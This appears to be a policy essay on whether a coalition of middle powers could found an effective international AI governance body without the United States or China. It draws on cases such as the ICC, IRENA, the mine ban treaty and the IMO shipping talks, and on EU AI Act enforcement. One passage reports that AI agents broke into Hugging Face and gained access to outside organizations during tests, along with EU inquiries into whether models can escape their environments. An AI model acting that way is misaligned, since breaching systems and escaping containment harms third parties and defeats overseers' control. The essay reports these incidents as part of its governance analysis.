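In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add inspections and an organization to carry them out. By the spring of 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a text of about 200 pages. It would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and accept visits, and allowed inspectors to investigate suspected violations. On July 25 the new Bush administration rejected both the text and the approach behind it. American officials said the inspections would expose trade secrets and work on defenses against biological attack without catching cheaters.

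The negotiators worked by consensus, so the talks stopped. In December the United States also tried to end the group's mandate. Members settled for annual meetings, and in 2006 they created a support unit with a staff of three, compared with about 500 at the OPCW.

The United States supported the chemical weapons treaty and refused the similar protocol on biological weapons, but the two differed in other ways that make the effect of American support hard to isolate. A useful chemical arsenal consists of many tonnes of material, which inspectors can find and count, whereas a dangerous germ can be grown from a tiny sample in equipment that also makes vaccines. Chemical companies had helped to design inspections they could accept, while American drug companies feared that inspections would expose their secrets. The United States also lost little by refusing the protocol, because the ban on biological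 weapons would continue without it.

China, Iran and Pakistan, among others, also disliked parts of Tóth's text and might have blocked it or weakened it further. The American rejection clearly ended the talks in 2001, but even with American approval they might not have produced an inspectorate, or might have produced one that didn't work.

AI resembles both chemical and biological weapons, because chips can be counted like chemical stocks and models are even easier to copy than germs. If the two treaties differed mainly because of what inspectors could see, a body that monitored large training runs would have better prospects than one that tried to track every dangerous model. If they differed mainly because of politics in Washington, neither body would make much progress at present.

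### An aviation body without the Soviet Union

In autumn 1944 the United States invited 55 governments to Chicago to plan postwar civil aviation. It had most of the world's transport aircraft and wanted its airlines to be free to compete on international routes. Britain, which had fewer aircraft, wanted an international authority to allocate routes and limit the number of flights. Australia and New Zealand went further and proposed that a single international body own and run the long-distance airlines.

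The conference did not settle this argument. It left most commercial rights to later bargains between pairs of governments and gave the new International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) the technical work, such as setting standards for navigation, pilot licenses and aircraft safety. The United States had sponsored a central body to handle matters where its airlines needed common rules, but kept that body out of matters where they expected to win. An interim organization started work in 1945, and the permanent one replaced it in April 1947, after 26 countries had ratified its founding convention.

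The Soviet Union had planned to attend the Chicago conference but withdrew shortly before it opened, objecting to the presence of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland. It did not join ICAO until 1970. In the meantime, ICAO wrote the rules for most of the world's international flights. So a central body can do useful work for decades with one great power as its sponsor while another stays out.

ICAO could work without the Soviet Union more easily than an AI body could work without China. Every government controls its own airspace, so a Soviet airliner flying to London had to obey British rules there. Few foreign airlines crossed Soviet territory. A Chinese model with published weights, however, can reach users everywhere without passing through a border checkpoint. A body without China could still write tests for models that companies sell in its members' markets, which is roughly what ICAO did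 for aircraft, but it could do little about accidents that begin in a Chinese laboratory.

ICAO has never been able to ground an airline, and for most of its standards, a country that does not comply only has to report the difference. Stronger pressure came from outside, starting in 1992, when the United States began checking whether foreign governments supervised their airlines to ICAO's standards. It restricts flights by airlines from countries that fail. The EU has published its own list of banned airlines since 2006. Both used access to their airports to enforce ICAO's standards, and the EU did not need American permission to do so.

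### Proposing, consenting and compelling

The table sets the five cases side by side.

| Organization | Who proposed it | What Washington did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Trade Organization | United States | Signed in 1948; Congress never approved | Other governments gave up by 1951 |
| World Trade Organization | Canada and the European Community | Opposed it until December 1993; approved it in 1994 | Began work in January 1995 |
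| Chemical weapons inspectorate | United States and others, in talks in Geneva | Signed in 1993; Senate approved in 1997 | Began work in 1997 |
| Biological weapons inspectorate | Members of the 1972 treaty | Rejected the text in July 2001 | Talks collapsed; support unit of three in 2006 |
| International Civil Aviation Organization | United States | Convened the conference in 1944; ratified in 1946 | Began work in 1947; Soviet Union joined in 1970 |

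An international body can be founded even if no great power proposes it. Canada and the Community proposed a body that the United States disliked, and it was founded, whereas the ITO, which the United States proposed, never was. The British plan for an AI compact should therefore not be dismissed just because Britain suggested it.

Consent mattered more, but the two failures do not prove that it was indispensable. Twenty countries could have started the ITO by themselves, and the supporters of the biological weapons protocol could have taken their text to a separate conference. In both cases they decided that an organization without the United States was not worth having. They decided this about trade in 1951, when much of the world depended on American money, and about biological weapons in 2001, when the United States had the largest biotechnology industry. Governments might decide differently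 about an AI body that only assessed risks or trained officials.

The United States also sometimes changed its position. It opposed the WTO for more than three years, then accepted it once GATT could no longer give American companies what they wanted. It ratified the chemical weapons treaty when staying out would have put it at a disadvantage from a known date. An AI coalition could copy the chemical weapons treaty by writing one that takes effect after a certain number of ratifications, as long as members have some benefit they can keep from outsiders.

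Compelling other countries to join took the most power. The United States and the European Community could make GATT of little use to its other members by leaving, because together they controlled the markets those members needed. Canada had made the same proposal as the Community, but it could not have pressured other countries by threatening to leave.

These cases are also a biased sample. The section includes only those in which American support was in question and seemed to matter, so they cannot show how often governments have founded organizations without that support.

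## Past organizations built without the United States

Other governments have several times completed agreements that the United States opposed. *Cooperating Without America* (Brem and Stiles, 2009) collects examples. According to the bookseller eCampus, the book's chapters cover small arms, child soldiers, climate, biosafety, landmines and the International Criminal Court, and the final chapter sets out to explain failures as well as successes.

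Bower's *Norm development without the great powers* observed that scholars had mostly studied how countries created treaties without the great powers and had rarely examined what those treaties achieved. His 2017 book, *Norms Without the Great Powers*, argues that law is partly a social practice, so a treaty can change what governments consider acceptable even if the strongest ones reject it. E-International Relations' *Review* of the book notes a growing view that strong rules may be worth having even if some countries stay out.

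### An energy agency with a German sponsor

The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) collects data on renewable energy and advises governments on using it. According to Inside Climate News' *50-Plus Nations Launch World's First International Renewable Energy Agency* (2009), IRENA was the German government's idea, and Denmark and Spain were essential early partners. The International Energy Agency already existed in Paris, but Danish official Hans Jørgen Koch complained that it had underestimated renewables for ten years, spent only 2% of its budget on them and admitted only OECD members.

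Before the founding conference of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), officials from 51 countries had agreed on a draft statute, financing and a procedure for choosing the first director and headquarters, according to IRENA. On January 26, 2009, 75 countries signed the statute in Bonn. The United States did not, according to DW's *Eco Answer to IAEA*. It joined within six months, by which time there were 136 participants, according to FMLink's *U.S. joins International Renewable Energy Agency* (2009). China became a member about five years after the founding.

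Germany did everything a sponsor does for the International Renewable Energy Agency, although accepting rules was easy because the agency has no power to impose any. Germany also shared the cost with a second middle power, the United Arab Emirates, which won the headquarters for Abu Dhabi with a generous offer of money.

IRENA has been effective at a modest job. Governments and companies use its figures on costs and capacity, and in 2023 a UN climate conference adopted a goal it had promoted, tripling the world's renewable capacity by 2030. IRENA probably had little to do with the spread of solar power, which owes much more to cheap Chinese panels.

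The agency was also among the bodies that President Trump ordered the government to leave in January 2026, DW reported. The next day, its director-general said he regretted the "announced intention" to withdraw (IRENA 2026). The announcement alone does not end membership, because withdrawal requires formal notice to the German government, the treaty's depositary. An American exit would remove roughly a fifth of the agency's core budget but very little of its information, because its data come from governments and companies worldwide.

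IRENA's sponsors were at the frontier of renewable energy. In 2009 Germany had more solar capacity than any other country, Spain was close behind, and Denmark was a leader in wind power. IRENA is therefore hardly a counterexample to the claim that founding an international body takes a great power, if "great power" means a country at the frontier of the relevant technology, as it does for AI in much of this debate. It is a counterexample if the term means the United States or China.

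### A criminal court that the United States now sanctions

The International Criminal Court (ICC) is a better counterexample. Its founders wanted a permanent court to try people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. A group of about sixty like-minded countries pushed it through. Canada was prominent in the group, and a Canadian diplomat, Philippe Kirsch, chaired the main negotiations in Rome in 1998.

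The United States also wanted an international criminal court, but it wanted the UN Security Council, where it has a veto, to control which cases the court took. The final text let the prosecutor open investigations independently. On the last night of negotiations, the United States proposed that the court need the consent of a suspect's government if that government was not a member. Delegates voted 113 to 17 not to consider the amendment. They then adopted the Rome Statute by 120 to 7, with 21 abstentions. The United States and China both said they had voted against it.

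The International Criminal Court came into being in July 2002, after 60 countries had ratified the Rome Statute. It now has 125 members, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, which pay much of its budget. The United States, China, Russia and India are not members. The court had a great power behind it if the EU counts as one because of its market, but not if the term covers only the strongest military powers.

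The United States first tried to limit the International Criminal Court's reach. Under President George W. Bush, it persuaded about a hundred governments to promise never to hand Americans over to the court. But it also found the court useful at times. In 2005 it let the Security Council refer the killings in Darfur to the prosecutor, and in 2011 it voted with China and Russia to refer Libya.

The ICC is a working court that has imprisoned people, but it has been much weaker against the leaders of powerful countries that have not joined. By the end of 2025 its judges had convicted fewer than a dozen people of the crimes it exists to try, all from armed groups and militias in Africa. It has no police and depends on governments to make arrests. The Philippines sent its former president Rodrigo Duterte to The Hague in March 2025, but Mongolia, a member, did not arrest President Vladimir Putin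 of Russia when he visited in 2024, despite the court's warrant.

U.S. sanctions are now testing whether the International Criminal Court (ICC) can survive. The first Trump administration sanctioned the court's prosecutor in 2020, and President Biden lifted those sanctions. A new round began in February 2025, after the court issued warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defense minister. By the ICC's count, that round reached thirteen judges and prosecutors. On October 9, 2026, the Treasury put the court itself on its sanctions list. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was "crippling its ability to operate", according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). A license lets the court operate normally for 180 days, which the State Department described as time for members to make progress on American concerns.

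The full US sanctions on the International Criminal Court take effect on April 7, 2027, and will punish companies and individuals that provide it with services. Van den Berg (2026), in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*, explains that the main dispute is still the one from Rome. The court claims jurisdiction over crimes that anyone commits on a member's territory, and the United States wants it to cover only members' own nationals. Anderson (2026), in *US sanctions*, describes the court as in "survival mode". MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three of the sanctioned judges are suing the US government.

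The court's members have so far not adopted the American demands to limit its powers, but on December 7 they unanimously set up a contact group of up to 11 countries to negotiate with Washington (van den Berg (2026), in *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*).

For almost a quarter of a century, the International Criminal Court worked without American sponsorship but with some American tolerance. The United States could always have cut it off from banks and software suppliers that need the American market, but chose not to. An AI body would be even more exposed to such pressure because it would probably run on American chips and cloud services. The body would be most likely to provoke that pressure by claiming authority over American developers, as the court does over American soldiers.

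### A landmine ban written outside the usual forum

In 1996, UN talks that required consensus produced new restrictions on landmines but no ban. That October, at the end of a conference in Ottawa, Canadian foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy surprised the other delegates by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a treaty banning antipersonnel mines.

Canada's method, later known as the Ottawa process, removed most of the ways a reluctant power could stop the talks. Only countries that already supported a complete ban could participate fully. They met outside the UN's disarmament forum, had a 14-month deadline, and could decide by a two-thirds vote when they failed to agree. Austria wrote the first drafts, Norway hosted the final negotiations, and a large network of campaign groups kept up public pressure.

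In the last round of talks on the landmine treaty, held in Oslo, the United States made its support conditional on an exception for mines in Korea and the right to delay compliance for nine years. The other countries refused. President Clinton declined to sign the treaty, but 122 countries did, and it took effect in March 1999.

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled landmines. Legal trade in the weapons has almost disappeared, and recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, although they have risen since. The treaty set up no inspectorate and only a tiny support staff, so it shows that a coalition can establish a rule but not that a coalition can build a central body.

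Some non-members also changed their behavior. The United States has hardly used antipersonnel mines since 1991, and in 2014 President Obama promised to follow most of the treaty's rules outside Korea. Bower's 2020 article on American policy, *Entrapping Gulliver*, is named after the giant whom many small people tied down, but the treaty constrained the United States fairly loosely. The United States had stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the treaty. President Trump dropped Obama's limits in 2020, and President Biden restored them in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine in 2024.

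The treaty has since lost members for the first time. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which never joined and has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty does not allow.

About 160 countries remain in the treaty, so it has not collapsed. But the governments that left had kept the ban for years, and they gave it up when they feared a country outside the treaty that had not kept it. A coalition that limited its own AI development would face the same problem. Its members might keep to the limits while they saw little military use for the technology, then leave if an American or Chinese system made them feel unsafe.

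### Concessions that did not win over Washington

The founders of the International Criminal Court and the Mine Ban Treaty kept strong rules and let the United States stay out, while those of the International Seabed Authority weakened its rules to try to bring the United States in.

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind and provided for an authority to license mining there. President Reagan refused to sign. He objected that mining companies would have to sell their technology to the authority's own mining enterprise, that the authority could limit production, and that other members could later change the mining rules without American consent. Most other rich countries also delayed ratifying it.

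By November 1993, 60 countries had ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, enough for it to take effect a year later. Almost all of them were developing countries, which could have started the International Seabed Authority alone but would have had little money and few companies able to mine the seabed. They chose to rewrite the deal instead, and a July 1994 agreement dropped the compulsory sale of technology and the production limits, gave the largest contributors a strong say over the budget, and guaranteed the United States a seat on the governing council if it joined.

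President Clinton signed the agreement and sent it to the Senate, which has never voted on it. The concessions helped bring in Germany, Japan, France, Britain, China and Russia, all of which had joined by 1997, but not the United States, which had asked for most of the changes. A coalition that weakens an AI body to attract the United States could likewise end up with weak rules and no American participation, although the changes might persuade other reluctant countries to join.

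The International Seabed Authority opened in Jamaica in 1994 and has issued about thirty contracts to explore for minerals. Chinese organizations hold five of them, more than those of any other country. Its members have argued for more than a decade over rules for commercial mining, and nobody has yet done any under its authority.

In April 2025, Trump ordered his government to speed up licenses for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. Within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for one. It had spent years working through the authority, with the Pacific states of Nauru and Tonga as its official sponsors, but it could now choose another regulator. The authority protested that only it could license such mining. It has no way to enforce this against a non-member, although its members could refuse to buy the minerals or penalize companies that helped extract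 them.

The authority shared out exploration effectively until the American move gave companies a serious alternative. A licensing body for AI would face this problem from the start, since most of the companies it wanted to license already work under American or Chinese law.

### A shipping rule stopped by threats

Recent climate talks at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, test whether an existing central body can adopt a rule over American opposition. The IMO has 176 members with one vote each. The United States is one of them, so the IMO is not an example of an organization built without it.

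The proposed rule, the Net-Zero Framework, would set two standards for how clean ships' fuel must be, both rising every year. Ships that missed the higher standard would pay a fee into a common fund, and those that also missed the lower one would pay more. In *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*, Zaritsky and Patrick (2026) put the cost at about $15 a year per American by 2030. They think the United States objects less to the expense than to a tax that its own Treasury would neither collect nor spend.

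In April 2025 American diplomats walked out of the talks and threatened "reciprocal measures" against supporters. The remaining delegations approved the framework anyway, by 63 votes to 16. Before the October meeting to adopt it, three members of Trump's cabinet threatened higher port fees, sanctions and a ban on ships entering American ports, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025). Saudi Arabia then proposed adjourning for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions.

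China, India and Panama had supported the framework in April but voted to adjourn in October. Japan, Greece and Cyprus had also supported it in April but abstained in October. Adopting the framework would have required two-thirds of the treaty members voting. Sixteen members had opposed it in April, and 49 supporters could have passed it only if no more than about 24 did so this time.

Delegates considered much the same text in the same organization only six months apart, so the two meetings are unusually good evidence on the difference between American absence and American opposition. An American walkout did not stop the majority, but targeted threats, or something else that happened in those six months, did. Oil producers were also lobbying. A government that votes for a delay may still want the rule, and China was among the rule's supporters again in December 2026, according to Carbon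 Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026).

The one-year delay has grown to at least two years. In May 2026 the State Department said its coalition had forced the IMO to negotiate on alternatives without the carbon charge (Pigott (2026), in *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax*). Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, reported that the framework still looked largely intact in September. But on December 4 the IMO's environment committee finished another session without a vote. It had only a three-page outline, which Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez acknowledged "is not agreed text", according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). The head of the US maritime regulator had reportedly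 threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from countries that supported the framework.

The outline is weaker than the framework. It replaces the two standards with a single one that would split at an unspecified date. It would also let shipping companies invest in clean projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. Any rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, with compliance from 2030.

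Most countries still backed the framework's basic design, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). Dominguez defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that a divided membership would struggle to agree on the detailed rules for implementing the framework (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). His concern is reasonable, but avoiding a vote also gives a determined minority something close to a veto in an organization that officially has none.

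### What the successes have in common

| Case | Could others create it without the United States? | Record |
|---|---|---|
| IRENA | Yes; the United States joined within six months | Effective at data and advice |
| International Criminal Court | Yes, against American and Chinese votes | Some convictions; weak against leaders of powerful non-members |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Yes, but with almost no organization | Largely effective among members, with some effect outside; five members have left |
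| International Seabed Authority | Yes, after large concessions | Licenses exploration; has not yet regulated any mining |
| IMO shipping rule | Not so far | Postponed in 2025 and again in 2026 |

The more successful projects required little of countries that stayed out. IRENA required nothing of the United States, and the mine ban did not restrict American mines. By contrast, the criminal court claimed jurisdiction over non-members' nationals, and the shipping rule would have charged American companies and consumers. The United States has responded to both with sanctions or threats of sanctions.

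The successes also did most of their work without the absent country's compliance. A member of the mine ban treaty can destroy its own mines even if the United States keeps its own, and IRENA can publish a report on solar costs without American permission. The International Criminal Court can try a militia leader whom a member hands over, but it cannot try Putin unless some government arrests him. Compliance can also become more important with time. Finland stayed in the mine ban treaty for more than a decade while Russia kept its mines, then decided to withdraw.

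All of these bodies were open to any country that accepted their terms, so openness cannot explain why some did better than others, but it probably helped them grow. IRENA went from 75 signatories to 136 participants in less than six months, and nobody had to renegotiate its statute to let the United States in.

### Great powers that join late

A coalition might hope that the great powers would join an AI body once it was working. The United States did this with IRENA, and China did it with IRENA, the seabed authority and the World Trade Organization, which it joined six years after it opened. In these cases membership offered benefits such as contracts, market access or influence over an agency's work, and it did not require the newcomer to give up weapons or expose its soldiers to prosecution.

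Neither country has joined the criminal court or the mine ban, even after more than twenty years. Great powers that object to a treaty's central rule do not seem to join simply because time passes. Late entry is therefore a reasonable hope for an AI body that shares research or trains officials, but unlikely for one whose main purpose is to restrain the countries that have stayed out.

Countries that join late can also leave, as the United States has announced it will do with IRENA. An organization that has come to rely on a great power's contributions may be less prepared for that power's departure than one that never had them, such as the International Criminal Court, which has never needed American dues.

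### Counterexamples and odds

The International Criminal Court was founded without a great power as sponsor, unless the EU counts as one. So was the International Renewable Energy Agency, unless Germany's lead in solar energy made it a great power. Both are therefore counterexamples to the claim that an international body always needs a great power to found it. They don't refute the claim that an AI body needs one to be effective, because neither organization has made a powerful country's companies change a product they wanted to sell.

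Like the trade and weapons cases, these cases are a chosen sample, so they cannot show how often such efforts succeed. People remember the mine ban because it succeeded, while many proposals that failed for lack of a powerful sponsor never reached a conference. Estimating a success rate would require a list of everything governments had proposed, including the failures. *Cooperating Without America* has the same limitation because it selected cases in which countries had pressed on without the United States.

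The successes are also not independent. Canada helped lead both the mine ban and the court, within a year of each other, and many of the same governments and campaigners worked on both. The United States was also less willing to punish its allies then. It refused to sign the mine ban but did not threaten Canada with tariffs for proposing it. In 2025, governments that supported a shipping charge had to consider whether their ships could still enter American ports.

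## What a coalition could do without the United States and China

American threats helped delay the shipping charge because few shipping companies can do without American ports. Middle powers also control things that others need, including parts of the chip supply chain and several of the richest AI markets. How much their central body could do depends on whether this leverage would persuade American and Chinese developers to share information or accept rules, and on how the United States might respond.

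### Machines, materials and memory

Brookings points out that the American technology industry depends on Europe, Japan and South Korea for much of the equipment and material needed for AI chips. ASML's lithography machines use light to print circuits onto silicon, and the German company Zeiss makes their optics. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in this process. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside a processor and supply it with data.

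An embargo on memory chips would cause shortages much sooner than one on chipmaking machines. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, chip factories could keep using the ones they have, so AI developers might not notice a shortage for a year or more. If South Korea stopped exporting high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia could run short within months. But chips are South Korea's largest export, and its government would be asking its two main chipmakers to give up some of their best customers for the sake of an international body.

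Customers also look for other suppliers. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean companies needed for chips and displays. South Korean factories kept running, and companies and the government invested in domestic substitutes. Japan lifted the last of the controls in 2023. ASML would be much harder to replace than a chemical company, but Micron, an American company, already makes high-bandwidth memory.

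The United States also has some control over these suppliers. Brookings notes that American export rules cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. ASML, for example, gets the light sources for its most advanced machines from a subsidiary in San Diego. An embargo by either the coalition or the United States would soon hurt both.

Brookings therefore advises middle powers not to use these goods as leverage, because doing so would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. This seems right for a body that wants to inspect American laboratories, since inspections are far too small a demand to justify the damage. The supply chain is more useful for deterrence. If Washington considered cutting off the coalition's supply of processors, it would have to take into account that coalition members make the memory inside them.

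### What a closed market would cost developers

Access to customers is a better source of leverage because a government can restrict it a little at a time. Suppose an American developer earns 100 a year, 20 of it from the coalition's members. The coalition can fine the developer 3% of its worldwide sales, the maximum under EU law, or exclude it from the members' markets. The table compares those penalties with the cost of obeying three possible rules. All the figures except the 3% are invented.

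| Rule | Cost of obeying | Cheaper than a fine of 3? | Cheaper than losing sales of 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test each model and report the results | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Wait some months before each release | 10 | No | Yes |
| Stop training larger models while competitors continue | 60 | No | No |

A fine is enough to get tests and reports from the developer. It would not get a delay unless the coalition could impose it repeatedly, but the threat of exclusion might. A larger coalition would help to get a delay, because if the EU acted alone and accounted for sales of only 9, the developer would rather leave than wait. Neither a fine nor the threat of exclusion would get a halt to training, even if the coalition accounted for half of the developer's sales.

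AI companies have responded to foreign regulation both by complying and by withholding products. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. Italy, a middle power acting alone, got an American company to change its product, but the changes affected only the service around the model and put little burden on OpenAI. In 2024 Meta instead withheld some new models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.

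Excluding a developer would also harm the coalition. Companies in member countries would lose tools that their competitors still had, and many users would look for substitutes. Brookings observes that Chinese models with published weights are close to the frontier and cost very little to obtain. A coalition that shut out an American model over safety might therefore push some of its users to a less safe Chinese one.

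### How the EU is using its powers

The EU is the only likely member with strong legal powers over frontier developers. The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Companies whose models could cause large-scale harm must address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can demand evaluations and restrict sales, and it can fine a company just for refusing to provide information (The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

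The Commission used the powers within weeks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August that it had ordered leading developers to provide information on security, safety and copyright. In October its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One question was whether they ran their models in environments the models could not escape.

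OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organizations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that both companies had voluntarily given documents to the EU's AI Office, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. On December 6, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies.

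The cases could fail because the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as failures to assess risk. Some lawyers doubt it. If the lawyers are right, the EU can regulate a model once a company sells it in Europe but has little authority over what happens before then, when some of the worst accidents may occur. A company could also avoid EU regulation of its most dangerous model by using it only internally in California.

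The AI Office is also short of people. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that about 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The research group Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission can draw on a panel of 60 outside experts, whom it called to a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on October 9 (European Commission). A coalition could add British and Japanese testers, who would probably help more than another set of rules.

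### What the United States could do in return

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off foreign users of American AI models. An export-control order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, until the government lifted the controls on July 1.

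The order also stopped all of an American company's sales of the two models, so Washington could not issue such orders often without driving customers elsewhere. But such an order could directly interfere with a coalition's inspections. European testers are foreign nationals, so if the order had come after August 2, the Commission might have demanded access to Mythos 5 while the US government forbade Anthropic to give it. Anthropic would have had to break either EU or US law, and it would probably have obeyed the US government, which can close it down.

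Washington could make a more precise threat by restricting access to processors. Brookings expects Washington might respond to a middle-power project by attaching conditions to licenses for advanced chips, tightening the terms of cloud contracts, raising tariffs on chips or invoking its security alliances. Even projects meant to reduce dependence would be exposed to these measures. Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors that is building models for robots, plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

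The coalition could not soon replace what it buys from the United States. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, much of it for AI. In July the EU invited bids for up to seven large AI computing centers, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion it hopes to raise from investors. The total is about $35 billion, or one-twentieth of what the five companies may spend in 2026. Brookings estimates that a serious joint effort in industrial AI would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national programs could plausibly provide tens of billions.

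A coalition could easily afford a central body, since even a large inspectorate would cost far less than one computing center. But its members spend much less on AI than the United States does, so they would have no good substitute for American technology if Washington retaliated. That risk would be most worth taking for functions that American developers can support cheaply and that Washington has little reason to punish.

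### Talks and scientific assessment at the UN

Holding talks and assessing published research require almost nothing from developers. The UN has tried both since 2025. In September 2024, an advisory group recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and UN members promised them in the Global Digital Compact. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations over the details, according to CSIS. On August 26, 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus.

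The United States let that resolution pass, though it was willing to stand alone. At the same meeting, it demanded a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it (United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The United States expressed its opposition a month later, when Kratsios spoke at the Security Council.

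By February 2026 the United States was demanding a vote on the panel's 40 members. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay voted with the United States against the appointments. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it suspected the Russian nominee of a conflict of interest. Well over half of the UN's members (117) voted in favor, although about seventy did not vote.

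This is good evidence that middle powers can steer a scientific body through the UN and keep it going when the United States turns against it. It is weaker evidence that they could found one over American objections, because no country voted against the founding resolution. The panel also had the support of one great power, since China backed it through a statement by the Group of 77 and China, although China did not act as its sponsor.

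The panel released a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, after about three months of work. It found that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (United Nations (2026)). According to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the panel found that the length of software task AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. The panel also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health.

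The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence. This probably makes the panel harder to attack, but another body has to turn its findings into rules. Critics writing in Tech Policy Press argued a week later that the report did not establish the panel's independence. The panel's mandate is to synthesize existing research, so it can do its job without a developer's permission, but the mandate does not oblige companies to tell it more than they publish.

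The Dialogue met in Geneva on July 6 and 7. Delegations came from 163 countries, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States took part despite its objections, but sent only a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and growth. The two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary, but the meeting produced no binding commitments.

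Before the meeting, the organizers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank training and other help for developing countries first, while most other groups put safety first. A coalition that wants a safety body would therefore have to offer most of the governments it hoped to recruit something besides safety. At a later discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize, some participants thought the UN report had moved the debate beyond training and into safety, but others found the Geneva talks abstract.

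The UN panel's members serve until February 2029, but the UN Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. CSIS argued in 2025 that American rejection greatly reduced the Dialogue's near-term relevance, because meaningful governance is difficult without the country that leads in the technology. The Geneva session has not really disproved this. It brought almost everyone together, which a coalition can clearly do, but it left developers free to go on as before.

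### Certification tied to market access

Standards need developers to adopt them. The best-known plan for encouraging this without inspecting every company comes from Trager and colleagues, who published *International Governance of Civilian AI* in 2023. They proposed an international organization that would certify jurisdictions instead of companies or models. It would work in four steps:

1. Members agree on minimum standards for how a country should regulate civilian AI.
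2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and supervises its own developers.
3. The organization checks whether the country's regulators are doing this properly, and certifies the country if they are.
4. Members refuse to import products that use AI from uncertified countries, and may also refuse to sell them AI chips.

Trager and colleagues modelled their proposal to certify jurisdictions partly on civil aviation, where the United States and the EU use airport access to enforce ICAO's standards. They favored certifying jurisdictions because national regulators could keep companies' secrets to themselves, and the international staff would need to examine only the regulators. A small secretariat could do this, and members would enforce the standards by restricting access to their markets.

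The plan works best if the largest AI producers are certified early, and the United States currently would not be. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers can voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release, but the order rules out mandatory licensing. If the standards required mandatory tests, members would have to carry out their most expensive threat first, by stopping imports of almost every leading American AI product on the day their certification system began.

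A coalition could reduce this problem by certifying individual companies whose governments refuse to take part. The EU has done something similar with airlines. In 2007 it banned all Indonesian carriers because it did not trust the country's regulators. Two years later it let Garuda and three others return after examining them separately, and it cleared the rest by 2018. Anthropic or Google could earn a certificate by accepting outside tests. The body would then need direct access to the company, which Trager and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

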